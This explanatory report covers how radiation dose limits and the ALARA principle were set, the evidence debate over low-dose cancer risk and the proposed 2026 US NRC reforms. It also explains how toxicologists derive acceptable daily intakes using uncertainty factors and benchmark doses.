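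National governments decide whether to adopt the ICRP's numbers. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), the United States had just finished a long revision of its own radiation rules when Publication 60 appeared and did not think it appropriate to reopen them. Largely for that reason, it kept its worker limit at 50 mSv a year, two and a half times the yearly average that the ICRP recommended as a limit.

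### Why the public limit is 1 millisievert

In 1977, the ICRP compared radiation risks to the public with everyday risks that people accept and can do little to change, such as the risk of using public transport. It concluded that a yearly risk of death between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 would probably be acceptable to anyone. If the risk of death is about 1% per sievert, a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a dose of 1 mSv a year for life. Yet the ICRP kept the yearly limit at 5 mSv. It expected average doses under that limit to stay below 0.5 mSv, partly because planners tended to overestimate the doses of the most exposed people. In 1985, it lowered the main limit to 1 mSv.

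For Publication 60, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) first tried to set the public dose limit with the method it had used for workers. It calculated the consequences of receiving 1 to 5 mSv a year for life and found that they gave "no easy basis for a judgement". The results suggested a limit not much above 1 mSv a year, but even at 5 mSv the change in death rates at each age was very small.

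The ICRP therefore also looked at natural radiation. Excluding radon, a radioactive gas that collects in buildings, natural sources give people about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that at high altitudes and in some geological areas. This variation may do some harm, but the ICRP thought it could hardly be called unacceptable. An extra 1 mSv a year from human activities is comparable to the difference between places, and the ICRP chose that figure as the limit.

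Unlike the argument for workers, this one uses the size of a risk that people already live with as a guide to how much others may add. But people cannot avoid cosmic rays, so the fact that they put up with natural radiation is weak evidence that they would agree to the same amount again from a nuclear plant. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the ICRP's own view in 1977, when it saw no reason why differences in natural radiation should affect the acceptable level of man-made exposure.

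The two arguments no longer lead to the same answer. The present estimate of fatal cancer risk is 5% per sievert, so 1 mSv carries a risk of about 5 in 100,000, five times the top of the range the ICRP thought acceptable in 1977. Keeping within that range would require a limit of 0.2 mSv. At 5.7% per sievert, 1 mSv a year over 80 years adds up to a detriment of about 0.5%, compared with about 4% for a worker at the occupational limit.

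The ICRP's framework for choosing dose levels gives some reasons for treating workers and the public differently. Workers gain something from the activity that exposes them, and they receive training and individual monitoring. Members of the public may gain little or nothing personally and usually do not know what dose they are receiving.

### Limits that are still margins

The older method is still used for parts of the body that a limit on effective dose might not protect from direct injury. In 1990, the ICRP set separate yearly limits for workers of 500 mSv to any square centimetre of skin and 150 mSv to the lens of the eye, to keep both below the doses that cause injury. It divided these limits by ten for the public, who may be exposed for nearly twice as long and vary more in sensitivity, a factor it called arbitrary.

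A safety margin is reliable only if the threshold it is based on is accurate. In 1977, the annual dose limit for the lens of a worker's eye was 300 mSv. The ICRP halved it in 1980 after finding that the doses it allowed over a career might cause small opacities that could later impair vision. In 2011, after evidence emerged of cataracts at still lower doses, the ICRP cut the limit to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years.

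### Justification, optimisation and limits

Since 1977, the ICRP has listed dose limits last among its three principles of radiation protection. Under the principle of *justification*, any decision that changes people's exposure must do more good than harm. Governments usually make this judgement, because it involves costs and benefits unrelated to radiation. The ICRP regards some uses, such as adding radioactive substances to toys, cosmetics or food, as unjustified almost without further analysis.

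*Optimisation* applies to whatever passes that test. Employers and regulators must keep the size of doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and social factors into account. This is the ALARA principle, which US officials have proposed dropping. The ICRP's wording changed from the "lowest possible level" in 1954 to "as low as practicable" in 1959, "as low as readily achievable" in 1966 and "as low as reasonably achievable" in 1973. Read literally, the 1954 wording would have required employers to spend any sum to avoid any dose.

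A hypothetical example shows what "reasonably" involves. Suppose a £10,000 shield would save each of 20 workers 2 mSv, or 0.04 sievert in total. At a risk of 4.2% per sievert, this would prevent 0.0017 of a case, where one case means harm equivalent to a typical cancer death. The shield would cost about £6 million per case prevented. A second shield at the same price would save each worker only another 0.1 mSv, and so cost about £119 million per case. An employer might well buy only the first, although the second would also lower the dose. This calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at small doses, and someone still has to decide how much preventing a case is worth.

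*Essentials of the System of Radiological Protection* (Rühm, Applegate and colleagues, 2025) describes optimisation as a flexible process for finding the appropriate level of protection. Specialists often have to repeat that the lowest dose is not the aim.

Justification and optimisation both weigh total benefits against total harms, so a plan could satisfy both and still give a few people very large doses. *Dose limits* protect those people by capping the total dose one person receives from all regulated sources. Planners also keep the dose from each source below a lower ceiling, called a dose constraint, so that several sources together do not exceed the limit.

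The limits apply only to planned, controllable exposure. They do not cover patients, because a cap might prevent an X-ray or radiotherapy that would help them. They also do not cover informed volunteers saving lives in an emergency, or radon in homes, for which regulators set separate reference levels.

### The edge of the unacceptable

In Publication 60, the ICRP sorted exposures into three classes. An exposure is *unacceptable* if people should not, on any reasonable basis, have to bear it in the normal operation of an activity that society can choose to do without. It is *tolerable* if it is unwelcome but people can reasonably put up with it, and *acceptable* if it needs no further reduction because protection is already optimised. The dose limit marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable exposures.

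Whether a dose below the limit is tolerable or acceptable depends on the cost and benefit of reducing it further, so no fixed dose separates the two. A dose of 5 mSv a year is merely tolerable if a cheap shield would halve it, but acceptable if every further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. An employer whose staff all receive 19 mSv a year may therefore be breaking the ALARA principle while complying with the limit.

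The estimated risk barely changes at the dose limit. A year at 19 mSv carries a detriment of about 8.0 in 10,000, and a year at 21 mSv about 8.8 in 10,000. The ICRP complains that many people nonetheless mistake the limit for a line between safe and dangerous, and it partly blames governments that write limits into law, which makes exceeding them an offence. When a worker exceeds the limit, the ICRP wants the regulator to examine the workplace but sees no need to place special restrictions on the worker afterwards. In 1977 it had already argued that a slight excess matters mainly as a sign that somebody has lost control of the source.

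If the limit is not a safe level, most of the protection has to come from reducing doses below it. According to the ICRP, employers into the 1950s tended to treat compliance as good enough and seldom deliberately acted on the advice to reduce doses further. The ICRP credits the later emphasis on keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) with substantial reductions in individual doses.

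### The next recommendations

The ICRP is reconsidering what it means by tolerable and reasonable. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports on the task group responsible. The paper links tolerability to dose limits and reasonableness to optimisation, and proposes a revised framework that considers people's well-being and the level of protection they achieve, as well as dose. It applies the framework to medicine, the nuclear industry, and emergencies and recovery after a nuclear accident.

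That work feeds into a wider review that will eventually lead to a replacement for Publication 103. *Keeping the ICRP Recommendations Fit for Purpose* (Clement, Rühm and colleagues, 2021) announced the start of this review. The paper suggests broadening the principle of dose limits into a duty to protect each individual in every situation, including emergencies. Strict limits would be only one way of doing so. It also proposes re-examining whether limits should cover one year, five years or a lifetime. If the ICRP publishes separate detriments for each sex and age group, it could still average them at the end to set one limit for everybody.

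Clement and colleagues expected the revision to take several years, and the previous one took about ten. The task groups on detriment are not due to send out drafts until 2027, so Publication 103 remains current, and it keeps the worker and public dose limits that the ICRP chose in 1990.

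## What if risk at low doses is not proportional to dose?

The ICRP estimates the harm from a few millisieverts (mSv) by extending a straight line down from the harm observed in people who received far more. If the true curve bends below 100 mSv, the dose limits may be too strict or not strict enough. Radiation researchers have argued about the line for decades, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider it.

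### How many people a study would need

Suppose researchers want to detect the deaths caused by a single dose of 10 mSv. They compare an exposed group with an otherwise identical unexposed group, and wait until everyone has died. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposal *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, and 10 mSv adds an estimated 0.05 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer. The researchers therefore have to distinguish a cancer death rate of 20.05% in the exposed group from 20% in the unexposed group.

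A standard formula gives the number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the risk without the dose and p₁ the risk with it. The 1.96 holds the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real effect. With p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.2005,

n = 7.84 × 0.3203 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 10 million.

| Dose | Added risk of fatal cancer, percentage points | People needed in each group |
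|---|---|---|
| 1 mSv | 0.005 | 1 billion |
| 10 mSv | 0.05 | 10 million |
| 50 mSv | 0.25 | 400,000 |
| 100 mSv | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 mSv | 5 | 1,100 |

Because the formula squares the difference in risk, a study of a tenth of the dose needs about a hundred times as many people. Real studies need fewer because they compare people across a wide range of doses, but most of their information then comes from the people with the highest doses.

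A large study would not be enough by itself. Suppose smoking adds 10 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. If smokers made up 30.5% of one group and 30% of the other, the extra smokers would raise the first group's cancer death rate by as much as a dose of 10 mSv would.

### Five possible curves

High-dose data are consistent with at least five curves at low doses. The ICRP uses the shallower line in the table below, because it halves the risk of solid cancer per unit of dose found among the atomic bomb survivors.

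| Curve at low doses | Extra cancer deaths if a million people each receive 10 mSv | What it would mean for dose limits |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper than at high doses | more than 1,000 | Limits allow at least twice the harm the ICRP estimates |
| As steep as at high doses | nearly 1,000 | Limits allow almost twice the harm the ICRP estimates |
| Shallower than at high doses | about 500 | The ICRP's estimate is about right |
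| Flat up to a threshold above 10 mSv | 0 | A limit below the threshold would prevent every radiation cancer |
| Falling at first (hormesis) | fewer than 0 | Reducing very small doses would do harm |

### What the nuclear workers' records show

Nuclear workers provide the most direct evidence because they receive small doses over many years, as the limits assume. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023), part of the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), pooled the records of 309,932 people in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. All had worked in the industry for at least a year and worn radiation badges. The study followed them through death registers and other records for an average of about 35 years, during which 103,553 died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers.

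The analysis compared workers who had different total doses but were alike in country, sex, age, decade of birth, social class and length of employment. It left out doses from the most recent ten years, because a tumour takes time to develop and kill. The excess relative risk was 0.52 per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.77. At that rate, the average worker's career dose of about 18 milligray (mGy), equivalent to 18 mSv for this kind of radiation, would raise the death rate from solid cancer by about 1%.

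To see what happens at low doses, Richardson and colleagues repeated the calculation for narrower ranges.

| Total career dose, mGy | Excess relative risk per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–200 | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| 0–100 | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

Below 100 mGy, the estimated risk per gray is about twice the overall figure. This is evidence of harm in a range where data from the atomic bomb survivors provide little, but it is weaker evidence that the curve is steeper there, since adding a bend to the model improved its fit only modestly (P = 0.11 for one kind of bend and 0.08 for another). Below 20 mGy, the data are consistent with anything from a substantial benefit to a risk nearly eight times the overall estimate. The interval for 0–50 mGy is a 90% interval. The more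 common 95% interval would be about a fifth wider, and its lower end would be roughly zero.

Richardson and colleagues had no individual records of smoking, so they looked for its effects indirectly. Leaving out lung cancer lowered the estimate only from 0.52 to 0.46. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause, showed little association with dose. Leaving out cancers of the lung and its lining, which asbestos would mainly affect, lowered the estimate to 0.43.

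It is harder to explain why the estimate was 0.20 per gray for people hired before 1958 and 1.22 for those hired later. A sixfold gap is difficult to attribute to biology. Early badges were less accurate, but the curve still flattened at high doses among later hires, so Richardson and colleagues doubt that measurement error is the whole explanation. They also warn that such groups may differ in other ways, including time since exposure.

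INWORKS counts against the ICRP's halving of the risk. Among male bomb survivors exposed between the ages of 20 and 60, the comparable figure is 0.32 per sievert. Halving it gives 0.16, which is below the INWORKS interval, although the survivors' figure is uncertain (0.01 to 0.50). Other worker studies fit the halving better. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.28 per sievert among 167,003 British workers, many of whom are also in INWORKS. Its interval, 0.06 to 0.53, contains both 0.16 and the INWORKS estimate of 0.52. At Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex, the estimate was three to four times lower than in INWORKS. The Mayak workers are the best human evidence for a lower risk from slow exposure, but many of the early workers received high doses that were poorly measured.

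### Thresholds and benefits

The argument for a threshold is that cells repair damaged DNA, and some respond to a little radiation by strengthening their defences. If these defences prevented all harm from small doses, the risk would be zero until the dose was large enough to overwhelm them. NRC staff argued in 2012 that this is unlikely, because repair would have to be totally effective, or a single radiation track would have to be unable to do any damage. The NRC also cites *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), which concludes that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. With a threshold that low, a dose at the US worker limit would still carry some risk.

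Some specialists make the more modest claim that there is no real evidence of harm at the US limits of 1 mSv a year for the public and 50 mSv for workers. Steven Biegalski, who heads the nuclear engineering programme at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this claim to E&E News in *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). It is true for the public limit but uninformative, since a study would need a billion people in each group to detect the effect of one year at that limit. For workers it is doubtful, because two years at their limit add up to 100 mSv, and INWORKS found a positive association in the range up to that dose.

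Supporters of hormesis claim that small doses protect health. They cite regions with high natural radiation and low cancer rates, but *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* notes that such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. The same review describes a study of Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, where the lung cancer death rate was far below the national average. Six years later, researchers divided the town's residents into two groups by the radon level in their homes and found no difference in cancer deaths. If radon had been protecting people, the group that breathed more of it should have had fewer cancer deaths.

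In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model (LNT), based largely on hormesis. Among other changes, the petitioners wanted the NRC to raise the annual dose limit from 50 to 100 mSv for workers and from 1 to 100 mSv for the public, and to end the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and none of the main scientific advisory bodies supported basing regulation on it.

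### An order to reconsider

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, as part of a plan to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. The order called LNT flawed. According to Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, it also stated that LNT and ALARA, the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", force nuclear plants to protect people against radiation below natural levels. That objection does not refute LNT, because under LNT an extra millisievert adds the same risk whatever the natural dose.

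The order told the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits. Under a purely determinate system, an employer would only have to show that doses were below the limit. A report from Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, argued for dropping ALARA and raising the limits for both workers and the public, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The Department of Energy, which has its own rules for its reactors, removed ALARA in 2025 without a public rulemaking.

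The NRC's proposal, released on 1 July 2026, changed less of the old system than the order had encouraged. The NRC found no "regulation-ready" alternative to LNT, which it called the most appropriate model available. It rejected determinate limits for cancer because nobody has established a threshold to base them on. It also kept the existing dose limits.

The NRC did not have to believe LNT was true to keep using it. In the same document, it accepts that the margin of error at low doses includes zero harm. But it needs some estimate of f, the link between dose and harm, to decide how much a reduction in dose is worth or how much risk a plant's releases pose to its neighbours. To use a threshold model, the NRC would need to know the threshold, and to use hormesis, it would need to know where benefit turns into harm. LNT requires only a slope, which the high-dose data provide. A disputed link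 can survive for a long time because doubt about it doesn't give a regulator another estimate to use. Its survival is therefore much better evidence that it is useful than that it is true.

### What would replace ALARA

The NRC objects to ALARA because employers and inspectors have come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "achievable", with no point at which they may stop reducing doses. It says companies differ widely in what they will pay to avoid a given dose, and most spend far more than its own guideline. Its proposed "graded approach" would tie particular actions to particular doses. US rules measure dose in rem (1 rem is 10 mSv) and millirem (mrem).

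| Expected dose in a year | Action under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Worker, 1 mSv (100 mrem) | Train the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker, 5 mSv (500 mrem) | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Worker, 50 mSv (5 rem) | Stop, or use a special procedure for higher doses |
| Member of the public, 0.25 mSv (25 mrem) | Compare the costs and benefits of reducing the dose |
| Member of the public, 1 mSv (100 mrem) | Stop, unless the NRC has approved a higher limit |

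The rules already require the training and monitoring. The public action level of 25 mrem would be new and appear in guidance as one acceptable way to comply. A company would not have to analyse doses below that level. The level would work like a threshold in practice, though the NRC does not say that smaller doses are harmless.

The NRC suggests using $5,200 per rem avoided, summed over everyone exposed, for the cost comparison. That is $520,000 per sievert. An employer using this figure would buy only the first of the two £10,000 shields in the earlier example, which cost £250,000 per sievert avoided, while the second cost £5 million. The NRC calculates the figure by multiplying the value society places on preventing a death by the cancer risk per rem. At a risk of 5 deaths per 10,000 people per rem, $5,200 per rem implies about $10 million per death. The replacement for ALARA therefore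 still depends on LNT, because it uses the same dollar value for each rem at any dose.

Two other changes would loosen the rules. A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below that limit. The ceiling on the yearly dose from a plant's radioactive releases would rise from 10 to 25 mrem, and a plant could propose a higher ceiling if reducing its releases cost too much. The NRC estimates that somebody who received 25 mrem every year for 70 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 0.09%, compared with 0.04% at 10 mrem.

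### Supporters, critics and savings

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was only "removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Nieh expects little change at existing plants but thinks companies designing small new reactors could move faster. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had already complained that ALARA in practice often means minimising doses without weighing the costs.

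The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical reason to change the use of either LNT or ALARA. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. When reporters asked whether doses might rise towards the limits, the NRC replied that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That reply is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own proposal, which cites evidence that any threshold for cancer would lie at or below a fifth of the annual worker limit.

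Two health physicists who spoke to Nuclear News supported parts of the plan. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that people have consistently misinterpreted ALARA, but noted that the NRC had not acknowledged key studies in favour of LNT. Bahadori also thought the strict ceiling on releases was useful because it makes it easy to rebut claims that plants harm their neighbours. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University liked the graded approach but wanted individual monitoring to start at 1 mSv a year instead of 5. Martinez also objected to letting workers exceed the annual limit without counting their lifetime dose, and suspected that some of the changes would just replace one kind of subjectivity with another.

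The NRC estimates savings of $9.53 million a year for industry, $244,000 for state regulators and $704,000 for itself. Bahadori called these sums "quite small" compared with the industry's operating costs, and pointed out that workers who felt less safe might cancel out the savings by demanding higher pay. The NRC says it could not quantify every benefit. Even so, savings of about $10 million a year are hard to reconcile with its complaint that ALARA has at times imposed significant economic costs, unless most of the benefit would come from reactors that have not been built yet.

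The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Public comments on the proposal closed on 31 August. On 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. No final rule had appeared by early December 2026, so the NRC's ALARA requirements still apply.

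## How does toxicology set a safe intake without data on human harm?

For most pesticides, food additives and pollutants, toxicologists have no group like the atomic-bomb survivors to study, and creating one would be unethical. Instead, they apply a safety margin to a dose that does no visible harm to animals. In doing so, they assume that the chemical causes no harm below a threshold dose. Regulators usually don't assume this for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA.

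### From a rat study to a daily intake

Toxicologists review the available studies for every kind of harm the chemical causes, from weight loss to deformed offspring. The harm that appears at the lowest dose is normally the *critical effect*, since a limit low enough to prevent it should prevent the others too. In the study that best captures this effect, they look for the *no-observed-adverse-effect level* (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which it found no harmful effect. If even the lowest tested dose did harm, the study has no NOAEL, and they use that dose instead, called the *lowest-observed-adverse-effect level* (LOAEL).

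Whichever dose they take from the study is the *point of departure*. They divide it by a set of *uncertainty factors* (UFs), each of which allows for a gap in knowledge or for variation:

safe intake = point of departure ÷ (UF₁ × UF₂ × …)

For food additives and pesticide residues, the result is usually an *acceptable daily intake*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls its version a *reference dose*. Both are amounts a person could take in every day for life without "appreciable risk". Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, point out that regulators have never defined that phrase in numbers.

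Suppose that researchers feed a pesticide to rats for two years and find liver damage at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day but none at 5. The NOAEL is 5. Dividing by 10, in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by another 10, because some people are more sensitive than others, gives

5 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg per day,

or 3.5 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. If the rats had eaten the pesticide for only 90 days, the regulator would normally divide by a further 10, because a lifetime of exposure might do harm at lower doses. The limit would then be 0.005 mg/kg per day, or 0.35 milligrams for the same person. The pesticide is no more poisonous in this version of the example. The limit is ten times lower only because the evidence is weaker.

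Some studies need another correction before toxicologists apply the factors. Animals in an inhalation study may breathe a chemical for six hours a day, five days a week, while people living near a factory breathe it continuously. EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) converts 100 milligrams per cubic metre on that schedule to a continuous exposure of 100 × 6/24 × 5/7 = 17.9 milligrams per cubic metre. The conversion assumes that harm depends on total exposure. If harm depends on peak concentration instead, the converted figure is stricter than necessary.

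### The five standard factors

| Factor | What it allows for | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Animal to human | People may be more sensitive than the test species | 10 |
| Variation among people | Some people are more sensitive than the average person | 10 |
| Short study to lifetime | Longer exposure may do harm at lower doses | 10 |
| Missing NOAEL | Every dose in the study had an effect | 10 |
| Incomplete data | A study nobody has done might reveal harm at a lower dose | 3 or 10 |

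The animal-to-human factor covers two kinds of difference. *Toxicokinetics* is how much of a chemical the body absorbs, where the chemical goes and how fast the body gets rid of it. *Toxicodynamics* is what the chemical does to the body once it reaches an organ. Small animals generally process chemicals faster for their weight, so the same dose per kilogram tends to affect them less. The EPA's review panel suggested allowing for this by dividing a rat dose by 4 and a mouse dose by 7, and then dividing by 3 for toxicodynamics. The combined factor would be about 12 for rats and 21 for mice, instead of the usual 10 for both.

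The factor for variation among people protects groups such as infants, the elderly and people who are genetically slow to break down a chemical. The panel would reduce it only if the data already came from the most susceptible group. If there is no NOAEL, regulators may use a factor below 10 when the effect at the lowest dose was mild. If the data are incomplete, they often divide by 3 when they lack either a prenatal exposure study or a two-generation reproduction study, and by 10 when they lack both. Since 1996, US pesticide law has also called for an extra factor of 10 to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different factor would be safe. The panel thought the standard factors would usually cover the same concern.

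A 3 in these calculations stands for the square root of 10, about 3.16, so two of them multiply to 10 rather than 9. Five factors of 10 would multiply to 100,000. The panel called a combined factor that large inappropriate, because a chemical with so many gaps in its data probably has too little evidence to support any limit. It recommended a maximum combined factor of 3,000 and advised against setting a limit that needs the full factor of 10 in four or more areas.

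According to *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells*, only two of the factors in this division reduce the projected risk: those for human variation and for a missing NOAEL. The other three move from one dose-response curve to another. In the worked example, dividing 5 mg/kg by 10 gives a guess at the dose that would affect people as 5 mg/kg affects rats. If people are ten times as sensitive as rats, this step only corrects for that difference and adds no protection.

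### Why a weak study can give a higher limit

The NOAEL has to be one of the doses the researchers chose to test. If a chemical begins to cause harm at 9 mg/kg, a study with doses of 2 and 20 mg/kg gives a NOAEL of 2, while a study of the same animals with doses of 8 and 80 gives a NOAEL of 8, and therefore a limit four times as high.

The number of animals also matters. If a dose harms a fraction p of animals, the chance that none of n animals shows harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten animals and a true rate of 31%, that chance is about 2.4%. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) therefore gives 31% as the upper confidence limit on the true rate when none of ten animals is affected. The upper limit is 17% for 20 animals and 7% for 50.

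A few animals usually fall ill, and the researchers must decide whether the number is larger than chance would produce. Two laboratories might test the same chemical at the same doses, one with 50 rats in each group and the other with 10.

| Dose, mg/kg per day | Rats affected, out of 50 | Rats affected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 |
| 40 | 41 | 8 |
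| **NOAEL** | **5** | **20** |
| **Limit after dividing by 100** | **0.05** | **0.20** |

The proportions of ill rats in the two studies are as similar as whole numbers of rats allow. But when no unexposed rat is ill, a one-sided Fisher's exact test finds a significant effect only if at least five of 50 exposed rats are ill, or four of 10. The large study therefore detects the effect at 10 mg/kg, while the small one does not detect it even at 20 mg/kg, where three of 10 rats are ill. As a result, the less expensive study produces a limit four times as high.

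A careful toxicologist would probably notice the rising numbers in the small study and refuse to call 20 mg/kg harmless. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), that choosing a NOAEL is partly expert judgement and that assessors may reach different decisions. They report that, over many studies, the average effect at the NOAEL is close to 10% for effects that an animal either has or does not have, and about 5% for effects measured on a scale, such as body weight. A NOAEL is therefore often a dose that has an effect, but the study was too small to confirm it.

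### The benchmark dose

In 1984, the statistician Kenny Crump proposed a different point of departure. Toxicologists choose a small but measurable response, such as an extra 10% of animals affected, and fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups. The *benchmark dose* is the dose at which the curve reaches that response. Because the curve is uncertain, they use the lower end of the confidence interval around the benchmark dose, usually at the 95% level, as the point of departure.

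For the two imaginary laboratories, a common choice of curve is

P(d) = 1 − exp(−b × dᵏ),

where P is the fraction of rats affected at dose d, and b and k are numbers chosen to fit the data as closely as possible. A response of 10% gives these results:

| | 50 rats per group | 10 rats per group |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark dose, mg/kg per day | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| Lower 95% bound | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Limit after dividing by 100 | 0.079 | 0.059 |

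The central estimates are similar, as they should be for the same chemical. The small study leaves more doubt about the curve, so its lower bound is further down and its limit is now stricter. A company that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to pay for more animals. The method can also give a value between the tested doses, and it often works when there is no NOAEL because every dose had an effect.

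In the large study, the benchmark limit is higher than the limit from the NOAEL, so changing methods does not always make regulation stricter. The benchmark method also makes explicit that its starting point is a dose expected to harm some animals. The EPA's 2002 panel could not agree on whether regulators should add another factor when the benchmark response exceeds 10%. More and colleagues apply the same uncertainty factors to both starting points. A typical NOAEL also has an unstated effect of about 5% or 10%, so adding a factor only for the benchmark dose would penalise that method for making its effect explicit.

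Regulators still have to choose the size of response for which they estimate a dose. The EPA asks for 10% in standard reports, because that is near the smallest effect most animal cancer studies can detect, but leaves the choice for setting a limit to case-by-case judgement. Regulators also have to choose the shape of the curve. EFSA's guidance reduces the influence of that choice by fitting 16 curves and averaging them, using Bayesian statistics, which can also include evidence from earlier studies. For a small, poorly informative study examined in *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026), a conventional method gave intervals that changed with the number of times the computer resampled the data, while the Bayesian intervals were stable. Some datasets are too uninformative for any method. If all the exposed groups show the maximum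 response, for example, the data contain almost no information about the dose at which harm begins.

### A limit revised in 2026

Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) forms when some refrigerants, pesticides and medicines break down, and it persists in the environment. In July 2026 EFSA published a new acceptable daily intake for it. Cavelier, Coja and colleagues (2026) explain the value in *Scientific Report on consumer health‐based guidance values for trifluoroacetic acid*. The working group collected 170 studies and position papers and excluded 84 that did not meet its criteria.

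Several effects of TFA could have served as the critical one. Rabbit fetuses had malformed eyes when their mothers received 250 mg/kg per day, but not at 60. Pregnant rabbits had enlarged livers and kidneys at 60, but not at 30. The group chose a drop in the thyroid hormone thyroxine in rats, for which the lower bound on the dose causing a 20% change was only 8.6 mg/kg per day.

It divided 8.6 by the usual factor of 100 and by another 5 for missing evidence, which gives 0.017 mg/kg per day. The rats had eaten the sodium salt of TFA, which is heavier than the acid, so the limit for the acid is 0.014 mg/kg per day. It applied the extra factor of 5 partly because nobody had submitted a long-term study, and partly because rats exposed from before birth had fewer immune cells in their spleens at every dose and nobody had tested whether their immune systems still worked.

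The previous limit was 0.05 mg/kg per day, measured as the salt. It came from a 90-day rat study in which the lowest dose for males was 9.9 mg/kg and the next was 98, so harm could have begun almost anywhere in that tenfold range. EFSA had divided 9.9 by 100, and then by 2 because the study was short. The new starting point is only 13% lower than the old one, so the limit fell by about two-thirds mainly because the total uncertainty factor rose from 200 to 500.

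If EFSA had used the EPA's default factor of 10 for a short study, the old limit would have been 0.01, lower than the new one. So for TFA, the choice between the two agencies' conventions could matter more than the difference between a NOAEL and a benchmark dose.

### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, recommended setting a safe intake by dividing the highest dose that had no effect in animals by 100, according to *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment*. Martin and colleagues describe the factor of 100 as arbitrary. Lehman and Fitzhugh expected the factor to cover differences between species, differences among people, and the possibility that chemicals in food make one another more harmful.

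In 1957, a joint expert committee of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization endorsed a safety factor of 100, "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". Its reasons included the diseases that people have and laboratory animals lack, the small number of animals tested compared with the number of people exposed, and the difficulty of estimating how much people eat. The acceptable daily intake became the international standard for additives, and later for pesticide residues.

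By the early 1980s, toxicologists were explaining the safety factor of 100 as 10 for differences between species multiplied by 10 for variation among humans, and no longer included combined effects in the explanation. In 1981, the UN bodies' joint meeting on pesticide residues decided that interactions between chemicals required no change in method, because the possible combinations were unlimited and there were very few data. It did not argue that a factor of 100 was large enough to cover them. The factor stayed the same even though it was now said to cover fewer things, which suggests that toxicologists fitted the explanation to the number.

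Data on pollutants are often poorer than data on additives, so toxicologists proposed further safety factors to account for short studies, missing NOAELs and other gaps. The EPA built these into its reference dose, which Barnes and Dourson described in 1988. Regulators could now set a limit from imperfect evidence, using a larger total factor when they thought the evidence was weaker.

### Replacing a default with data

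Regulators use a factor of 10 for species differences when they haven't measured those differences, and another 10 for variation among humans. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each 10 into 4 for toxicokinetics and 2.5 for toxicodynamics, so that a regulator with data on one part could replace its default value and keep the other. The International Programme on Chemical Safety adopted his scheme a year later, but split the factor for human variation evenly, into 3.16 and 3.16.

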